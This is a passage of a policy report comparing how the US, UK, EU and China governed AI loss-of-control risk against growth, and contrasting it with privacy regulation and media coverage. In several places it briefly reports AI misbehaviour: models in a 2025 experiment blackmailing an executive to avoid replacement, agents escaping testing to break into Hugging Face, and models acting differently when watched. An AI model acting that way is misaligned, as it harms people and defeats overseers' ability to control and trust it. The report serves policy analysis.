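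Later sections of the plan proposed work relevant to loss of control. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed a section on federal testing of frontier models for new national security risks, including cyberattacks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation highlighted a call for investment in interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. The group supported this research partly on military grounds, arguing that commanders can't rely on a system whose behaviour even its makers can't explain. This research could also help people keep control of a model that resists them, but the plan's call for it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

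In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began to reconsider its position on testing. Some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump then postponed signing an executive order on vetting AI because he thought such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days for review, down from up to 90 in the May draft.

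Under the order, agencies develop secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and set a score above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency runs the tests. A developer can then volunteer a model for testing and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* also quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

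PPC Land, in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), found the new order's structure close to the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. But the new order covers loss of control more narrowly, because Biden's definition included weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, while the 2026 threshold depends on cyber capability alone. Hacking skill is relevant to loss of control, since an AI agent that can break into computer systems has one of the skills it would need to escape, as the Hugging Face breach soon demonstrated. However, a hacking test measures only part of capability, which is one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control, so a deceptive model with mediocre hacking skills would fall below the threshold.

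Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought it contained the basis of a workable system but should have been mandatory. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had argued from the start that the programme was involuntary in practice, and in *What Should Be Done* (2026) he cited the events of that June as confirmation.

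On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice, the public lost all access until the models returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model more widely only after the administration agreed. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that by mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could have early access, though a White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

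Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress called the result a de facto licensing system. His article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, describes what was still unknown about it (Conner, 2026). The administration had finished its framework in August but had not published it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Whether companies can share models matters to Britain, whose own institute tests American ones.

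The secrecy also makes it impossible to tell how much weight the US government gives to loss of control, because officials could be checking for deceptive behaviour or only for hacking skills. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts and could use secret criteria to punish a company it disliked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly worried that an administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on speech.

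The legal basis was weak as well. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the department had trouble showing that a foreigner's potential access to a model's future answers counted as an export. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

State rules are more explicit, since California's law lists loss of control among the incidents developers should report. New York has also passed laws on frontier models. These laws may not last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

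### The United Kingdom

The British government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* named loss of control and misuse as the two priorities for the 2023 Bletchley meeting. The government opened the AI Safety Institute that November with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances, according to its overview, *AI Safety Institute*. The institute could test models and publish research, but it had no power to stop a release.

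Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to fill that gap with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the new government had not yet delivered them and faced competing aims, since it also wanted AI to improve growth and public services. The government published its plan for growth first. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 cited an estimate that full adoption of AI could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year to the economy over a decade.

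A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all forms of misuse. The government announced the new name, a criminal misuse team and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow in a press release titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

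Kyle's remarks to MPs on the day of his letter suggest that Britain had not dropped loss of control, despite the impression those documents give on their own. He said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, as UKAuthority reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

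The institute's grants are better evidence than such statements, which ministers and chairs usually make about a reorganisation. Its first fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 per project for research that included "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Researchers were therefore still studying loss of control, though officials justified the first fund by arguing that public confidence would increase adoption and so growth.

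The UK AI institute's move from safety to security excluded bias, a present harm, more clearly than it excluded loss of control. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025) quotes the government as saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks.

The promised law did not appear in 2025 or 2026. Breese wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (October 2026) that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to cover. By December, ministers had decided to seek an international agreement before legislating, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

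Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, began promoting a global AI agreement in September. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker that could use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to negotiate one. On 30 November he made human control his main theme when he told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's caveat that it remained "highly uncertain" and its judgement that current safety techniques "have significant limitations".

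The institute was particularly concerned that AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, which brings closer a point where AI improves itself without human direction. Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check their work; and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. He presented human control as a way to protect growth. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office also announced a cabinet committee to unlock AI's opportunities and manage it safely, and cited £500 million in the latest budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The £500 million therefore covers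 quite different work as well as loss of control.

In December, Krasodomski (2026) proposed in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article from the London think tank Chatham House, that Britain use its G20 presidency to agree global guardrails against loss of control. Krasodomski warned that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China. Neither will be easy to persuade. The United States, which chaired the G20 before Britain, made "limiting regulatory burdens" part of its first theme, according to the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026).

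The economic argument for putting the international agreement first is that if Britain alone imposed strict duties, developers could put their offices and data centres elsewhere. British law would also do little about a model that a company trains in California. A divided cabinet can use the same argument to postpone a difficult bill, and Burnham himself acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and two colleagues at Chatham House examined how a crisis could bring about the coordination that governments had failed to achieve, and recommended ways to prepare for such a crisis.

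### The European Union

The EU comes closest to imposing a legal duty on loss of control. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly addresses threats to health, safety and fundamental rights from particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and sets extra obligations for the largest ones because they could cause "systemic risk", meaning harm to society as a whole. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

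Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, lists possible risks, including models that copy themselves or train other models, and unintended problems of control, in wording close to that of the Bletchley Declaration. A recital helps courts and officials interpret the law but does not itself create an obligation.

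The code of practice of July 2025 turned this into steps companies could follow. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to examine four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code lists warning signs for loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model against it, and send a report to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

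The Commission drew up these rules while growth was becoming its main concern. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind in productivity, partly because complex regulation held back its technology companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. The same month, the Commission decided to withdraw a proposal on liability for harm from AI.

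In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a larger retreat, delaying the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Officials said companies needed technical standards that were not ready. The proposal barely changed the chapter on systemic risk, so the rules on loss of control went ahead while the European push for growth delayed protection against a present harm, discrimination in hiring and lending.

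This doesn't show that the Commission considered loss of control more urgent. Those duties had already taken effect in August 2025 and applied to a small number of companies, most of them American, so a delay would have saved European businesses less money. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines, only in August 2026, which probably explains why it needed an agreement with Anthropic to see Mythos. It confirmed that agreement on 1 June, according to PPC Land. Germany has meanwhile founded a national body and, according to a headline from the legal research group LawAI, named it an AI Security Institute, like Britain's.

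### China

China's government has described loss of control in more dramatic terms than any of the other three. In September 2024, a national standards committee for cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Most of it deals with familiar problems such as unreliable outputs, data leaks, bias and criminal use, but one passage describes a possible future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The second version, published in September 2025, added trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control to its principles. China gave the risk more prominence in the same year that the United States revoked its definition and France left the subject out of its summit.

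Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. The binding rules for chatbots and similar services concern what the public can see. Providers must register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, and pass a security assessment that checks for prohibited political content, among other things. The James Madison Institute describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may tell them. A government with that power could also require tests for deception or self-replication, but controlling what a model tells its users is different from controlling what an agent does.

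China's plans for AI growth have dates and numbers. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation, and calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The safety framework has no comparable target, such as a share of models that must pass a test before release. Superiors judge local officials largely on results, which gives those officials a stronger reason to pursue the measurable growth targets than the safety goals.

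Chinese leaders describe development and security as aims to pursue together, as their ambassador did at the Security Council. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A name change like Britain's, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, would therefore not show in Chinese, and English translations of Chinese documents can make a policy sound more about safety, or more about security, than its writers intended.

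### The reasons for putting growth first

Officials in all four places give productivity as a reason, and it is the easiest one to defend. Experiments show that AI makes people faster at many tasks, and governments can spend the resulting tax revenue. But most of the gain comes from wide use of AI, which doesn't require developers to release each new model as soon as possible. Delaying a model by a month for testing would cost the economy little if the model then stayed in use for a year, though it would cost the developer more because a competitor might release first.

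British ministers also used productivity as an argument for safety work. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement on the institute's renaming published by UK Parliament, the government promised prosperity from AI but added that "none of that is possible" unless it could reduce the risks. This argument protects research when money is short, but it supports only the safety measures that make people more willing to use AI. It would not support a rule that kept a popular and profitable model off the market, even if the model were dangerous.

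Rivalry between states is the harder argument to answer. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the most capable systems might come from a country with less concern for American interests, and the world might be no safer. This argument assumes that the rival would not slow down in return and that whoever builds the most capable system will be able to control it. American officials have some evidence for the first assumption, since China has set a target date for leading in AI. People worried about loss of control dispute the second, and if they are right, a country could win the race without gaining the military advantage its leaders wanted.

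Governments also talk about rivalry more at home than in documents they write together. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry about AI. He takes this as a sign of real cooperation, but it is weak evidence of what governments intend because G20 members adopt texts by consensus, so any of them can block hostile wording.

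Trump's treatment of Anthropic further complicates the argument that rivalry is a reason not to regulate AI. Although his administration was committed to winning the race, it used export controls, a tool for keeping technology from foreigners, to take a leading American company's model away from the public for almost three weeks. Rivalry therefore also gave the government a means of restricting a model. Axios, in *Trump's shadow AI policy*, described the outcome as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which may have created more uncertainty for investors than a published rule would have.

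Investment gives governments a closer interest in particular companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* quotes British officials who hoped for more agreements like the one with Anthropic as a step towards "turbocharging productivity". The government that wants Anthropic's help with growth also runs the institute that tests Anthropic's models. This arrangement gives the institute access it could not demand by law, so the institute depends on companies' goodwill. It also gives ministers a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, though no public evidence shows that they have softened a test result.

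### What lasted through 2025

| | Survived 2025 | Did not survive 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The testing office, under a new name; a call for research on control | The duty to report training runs and test results; evasion of human control as a named federal threat |
| United Kingdom | The institute, and grants for oversight and control research | "Safety" in the institute's name; bias as a focus; early progress on the promised law |
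| European Union | Duties on the most capable models; loss of control in the code | The proposal on AI liability; the Commission's support for the original date for high-risk uses |
| China | The description of loss of control, with more prominence | A comprehensive AI law in the State Council's yearly legislative plan |

Framing the issue as one of security kept some work on loss of control going. Research on control continued in Britain and had official support in the United States, and testers in both countries kept measuring skills that an escaping system would need. The security framing protected this work best where loss of control and deliberate attack call for the same test, as with hacking. It did less for questions that involve no human attacker, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched.

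Outside Europe, institutes lasted longer than legal duties, perhaps because their scientific staff cost little and were useful to ministers who cared mainly about cyberattacks. A US executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it, and a British manifesto promise has no legal force, whereas changing the EU's AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

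The difference mattered once attention returned in 2026. Burnham could ask an institute with three years of experience for its assessment and publish the answer. The European Commission had a list of risks, a reporting system and, from August, the power to impose fines. US federal officials still had testers, but no reporting duty to enforce and no export category for model weights. After the containment failures that summer, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI asked for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate serious cases.

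## Why did privacy get laws and regulators before loss of control did?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the incident reports and powers of investigation that Arnold wanted for AI in 2026 were already routine in European privacy law. A company that leaked personal data normally had 72 hours to tell a regulator. The regulator could demand documents, fine the company and order it to stop using the data. Lawmakers had built this system over half a century, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

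The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Governments were moving paper files onto computers, and critics feared what officials could learn by combining records from different departments. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link citizens' files through a single identification number. The outcry led to a law in 1978 and a regulator, the CNIL. The government had given up the plan by then, so French lawmakers acted on privacy when the danger, like that of loss of control, still lay in the future.

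A 1995 EU directive required every member state to have an independent data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gave these authorities a common set of powers, including fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU, which is how an Italian regulator could act against a company in San Francisco.

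### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about the leak in the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its later decision on a fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president alone signed an emergency order under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for a board meeting.

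The order, translated as the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), does not mention the leak. The president relied on four broader findings: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) matches these findings to articles of the GDPR. The leak served as a focusing event that the regulator used to take up larger problems.

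The Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and gave the company 20 days to respond. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data, so OpenAI itself blocked access to ChatGPT there. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

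OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. On 11 April the regulator set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had, and the service returned that day. The company had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and a form for objecting to that use. Users could refuse to have their conversations used for training. OpenAI named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis, which lets a company use data without consent if its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. New users had to enter a date of birth, though a child could enter a false one.

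OpenAI could not fix its model's false statements about people. It told the regulator that it was still researching how to correct them, and it invited people to send requests by email or through the form. A company can produce a notice or an opt-out form in a few weeks, but accuracy depends on how the model behaves. Regulators would face the same difficulty with loss of control, because a company would have to change the model to remove a tendency to deceive.

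In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 turnover. Of this, €9 million was for failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the leak to the regulator. The leak had potentially affected 440 of the 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. The remaining €5.68 million was for how OpenAI handled a publicity campaign. The regulator had told it to inform Italians about their rights through radio, television, newspapers and the internet, in terms agreed in advance. The company instead arranged a newspaper interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, and bought space in two papers without consulting the regulator.

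On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision, so OpenAI never owed the fine. The court ruled only that the wrong country's regulator had imposed it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had begun formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, but the court held that an unfinished case must move to the new lead authority. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

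This reasoning may leave some violations beyond any regulator's reach. *Establish, Then Escape*, a legal commentary on the ruling, casts doubt on whether Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an EU office a month before one of those authorities fined it, the fine would be invalid under the Rome court's reasoning, and perhaps no other regulator could impose a new one.

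No authority elsewhere in Europe had issued a fine. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision on its launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The article raises the possibility that hostility to regulation had influenced the regulators. But it appeared before the court published its reasons, which concern only jurisdiction.

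Regulators achieved more by intervening quickly than by punishing companies. Besides the Italian changes, the Cross-Border Data Forum describes how the Irish authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause training on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 the same authority went to court to stop X from using public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

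### Privacy in the early ethics guidelines

Privacy was also a common topic in the ethics guidelines that companies, governments and researchers published in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 such documents and found privacy in 47 of them, or 56%. It ranked fifth, behind transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), and responsibility and the avoidance of harm (60 each).

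Loss of control had no category of its own. The researchers coded words such as "safety" and "precaution" under the avoidance of harm, and by harm the guideline writers usually meant discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily injury. At least five of the 84 documents came from data protection authorities or their international conference. Privacy officials therefore helped write some of the lists that included privacy, whereas the first AI safety institute would not exist for another four years.

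*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) used a smaller sample and a stricter test, counting an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole document was very short. Privacy met this test in 18 of 22 guidelines, the same number as fairness, while human oversight, control or auditing met it in 12. Hagendorff reported that none discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and considered this justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative". An earlier version of the paper (Hagendorff, 2019) said that no guideline discussed existential threats and called this the most striking gap.

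Both versions overstate how much the guidelines neglected loss of control. Hagendorff's sample included the Asilomar principles, which cover self-improving AI, and the OpenAI Charter, which is entirely about artificial general intelligence. He is more convincing when he argues that the most common principles were those for which engineers already had technical remedies. Privacy had several, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to data to protect individuals' identities.

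A later review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) found growing agreement on the same five principles. These counts reflect what people writing about AI chose to mention, but they cannot explain why privacy had laws. Of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 88% appeared after 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR. Privacy law probably influenced these documents more than they influenced it, with writers listing privacy partly because the law already required companies to protect it.

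### What a regulator can work with

After a data breach, a regulator can usually find the victims, as the Garante did with the 440 users. A severe loss of control might harm nearly everyone, but until it happens nobody has a harm to report. Victims of smaller incidents are easier to identify. Hugging Face knew that it was the victim in July 2026 and could reconstruct what the agents had done. People whose privacy has been violated don't always know it, however. The Garante thought OpenAI might have collected information about the whole Italian population, including people who had never used ChatGPT and had no reason to expect it.

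Anyone in the EU who believes a company has misused their data can complain to a regulator, which must look into it. France received at least five complaints about ChatGPT, and a security researcher in Poland complained that it had invented details of his life. The Garante (2026) describes how reports about deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images of real people, led it to investigate and then warn people who use tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make them. Citizens have no comparable right to make an authority examine a model that resists shutdown. California comes closest, with a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. But this difference matters less than one might expect, because the Italian inquiry into ChatGPT needed press reports and an alert regulator rather than a complaint.

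Privacy's greatest advantage seems to be that violations are easier to prove. In March 2023, an official could see that the required notice was missing from OpenAI's website. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they follow the rules. The Garante did not have to prove that training had hurt anyone, only that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before training began. Evidence about loss of control is much harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test, and experts disagree about how far laboratory results apply outside the lab.

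Privacy law is enforceable in large part because lawmakers did not require regulators to prove that each use of data caused an injury. Similarly, they could require AI developers to run certain tests, keep records and report incidents, and an inspector could check compliance without settling how likely a catastrophe is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes roughly this approach. Compliance would not prove that a model was safe, just as a privacy notice doesn't prove that a company handles data well.

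Privacy probably benefited most in 2023 from already having a regulator. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had staff, legal powers and an emergency procedure, so it could act within ten days. The new AI safety institutes had no such powers. But having a regulator only explains why an issue keeps getting attention, not why it first got enough attention for someone to create the regulator.

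Even a well-staffed regulator needs legal grounds to act. The GDPR applied to ChatGPT because people in Italy were using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing and had no customers, so a power to withdraw products from the market would not have helped. A regulator for loss of control would need access to developers' systems before release, which companies resist far more than demands for better privacy notices.

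### The American exception and the European retreat

The United States has no general federal privacy law, despite enormous, provable data breaches with identifiable victims and many angry customers. Congress has passed laws for particular subjects, such as health records and children's data, and left the rest largely to the states and to consumer protection officials. In 2022 a House committee approved a comprehensive bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor. Lawmakers disagreed over whether it should override stronger state laws and when individuals could sue. The dispute over state laws has returned almost unchanged in the debate on AI. California, which passed its own privacy law in 2018, was also early to legislate on loss of control, which suggests that a legislature's willingness to regulate technology companies matters at least as much as the type of risk.

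The European Commission has proposed loosening privacy rules, too, for the sake of economic growth. In May 2025 it proposed exempting many companies with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of how they use data. That November, in the same package as its delays to the AI Act, it proposed amending the GDPR. The amendments would explicitly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop and run AI. Information would count as personal data only for holders who could realistically identify the person. Companies would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so.

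Under that last rule, OpenAI might not have had to report the leak of March 2023, which the Garante rated as low in severity. The Commission presented the changes as a way to remove uncertainty that deters European companies from building AI, and Meta's pause of almost a year shows that delay is a real problem. Europe's data protection authorities accepted the looser reporting rule but urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition of personal data, because the law would no longer protect some information at all. The Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act changes in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026), but the GDPR amendments were in a separate proposal.

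People still challenge EU privacy protections on the grounds of economic growth, even though privacy has an established law and a regulator in every member state. But because these exist, the Commission has to propose amendments in public and win votes for them, and officials with a legal duty to defend privacy can object.

### Where the two concerns meet

Keeping the records needed to detect loss of control can conflict with protecting privacy. Investigators need to know what an AI agent did to find out whether it evaded its limits, and Clément Delangue's proposal to the Security Council would have developers share full records. But if an agent handles someone's email, its log will be full of messages from people who never agreed to use it. The GDPR requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it, while an investigator looking for a slow change in behaviour may want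 several years of logs. A developer can reduce the conflict by recording actions and permissions separately from the content of messages, and by restricting access to the content. Investigators may still need that content, because deception may be visible only in what the model wrote.

The Italian case posed a similar problem, because the Garante wanted OpenAI to keep young children off ChatGPT, and a reliable age check requires more personal data. OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, which could check an identity document or estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. Yoti guaranteed that it would not share any of the verification data with OpenAI. An independent body could hold sensitive agent logs on similar terms.

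Conflicts over surveillance are harder to resolve through technical design. Governments worried about dangerous AI may want identity checks on anyone who rents large amounts of computing power, or automatic scanning of conversations for signs of misuse. These measures could catch an AI agent acquiring resources it should not have, but they could also let officials watch people who have done nothing wrong. Privacy law would at least require governments to disclose what they collect and why, although European law leaves national security largely to the member states.

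Privacy and loss of control overlap most clearly in the case for limiting what AI agents can access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models access to the email of a fictional company, where they found evidence of an executive's affair and a plan to replace them. Many then threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. An agent that can open only the messages it needs has less information to leak or use as a threat. European regulators can already require this limit, because the GDPR forbids companies from using more personal data than a task requires. The rule does not cover an agent that works only with code.

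## How do news media choose which AI risks to report?

Press reports of the ChatGPT leak prompted Italy's inquiry in March 2023, so coverage of a small software fault helped take the chatbot offline across the country.

Editors have room for only a few AI stories a day, and they do not usually choose them by ranking the dangers. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that an event is more likely to become news if it is unexpected, bad and easy to understand, and if it involves powerful countries or famous people. The size of the event matters too, but a large danger that lacks the other qualities can go unreported for years.

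### What turns a risk into a story

Galtung and Ruge thought that an event is most likely to be reported when it fits the rhythm of publication. One of their examples was a dam, which goes unnoticed during construction and makes the news on the day it opens. An AI agent that escapes its test environment and attacks a company suits a daily paper well, but passive loss of control happens too gradually to produce a single event to report. Similarly, a data leak is easier to report than the steady collection of data behind it. The economic benefits of AI also build up slowly, but companies give the media events to report by launching products.

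Reporters also prefer stories that are new to their readers. This currently helps loss of control more than privacy, because readers have seen many reports of data breaches and very few of AI agents escaping. The same preference favours whoever makes the most extreme claim so far. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, a critic complained that the demands in the press in spring 2023 went within days from a six-month pause in AI development to a willingness to bomb rogue data centres. The second demand came from an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would kill everyone. As escapes become less novel, a second one will probably need to do more damage than the first to get as much coverage.

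Conflict gives a story two sides and gives reporters a reason to return to it the next day. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that American reporters "index" their coverage, meaning that the range of views they present roughly matches the range they hear from leading politicians and officials. If he was right, loss of control would get little coverage while politicians ignored it, even if scientists were very worried, and much more once a president quarrelled with AI companies about it. Privacy became the subject of such a conflict when the Italian regulator confronted OpenAI. Economic benefits rarely cause disputes until someone raises the question of job losses.

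Risks also get more coverage when well-known people talk about them. Prizewinning scientists, company heads and employees who resign in protest warn about loss of control, whereas the victims of a privacy breach are usually numerous and unknown. Company heads also promote AI's benefits, often in the same interview. *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a Freethink commentary on the coverage of 2023, argues that reporters should tell readers about the two communities that shape discussion of AI risk. These are the rationalists, who try to improve human reasoning, and the effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Readers could use that information to judge a source, though starting in a small group doesn't make an argument wrong.

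Much AI news begins with a company. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen studied six British news outlets over eight months of 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Companies announce what they want to sell, so reliance on their announcements mainly favours stories about benefits. It works against privacy stories, because companies don't promote their own data leaks. Loss of control is an exception among the risks, because AI companies announce frightening results about their own models, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

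Few reporters can test a frontier model themselves, and many of the people able to do so work for its developer. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024), Nielsen wrote that industry sources tend to lead AI reporting and that reporters often take their claims at face value. *Columbia Journalism Review* later gave the example of *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who had passed on a forecast from people in AI laboratories and government that AI able to match humans at any cognitive task would arrive within two to three years.

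Dependence on experts can also keep a risk out of the news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a Canadian study in which Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge found mainstream outlets reluctant to cover controversies about AI. Canada was promoting its AI industry as a national cause, and journalists were in a weak position when dealing with technical experts. How reliance on experts affects coverage of loss of control therefore depends on what those experts want to talk about.

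### What researchers have counted

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz looked furthest back, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which covers 30 years of *The New York Times* up to 2016. The newspaper's discussion of AI increased sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs nevertheless grew in the later years, as did hopes for health care and education. Loss of control was therefore a subject in at least one American newspaper well before ChatGPT. Privacy is not among the study's main findings.

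A later study by Nguyen, which Bruinsma and colleagues also review, found that 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly addressed risks. Nguyen sorted these risks into cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance, and biased data. Surveillance is partly a privacy matter, but no category covers loss of control, so the study doesn't measure how often newspapers discussed it.

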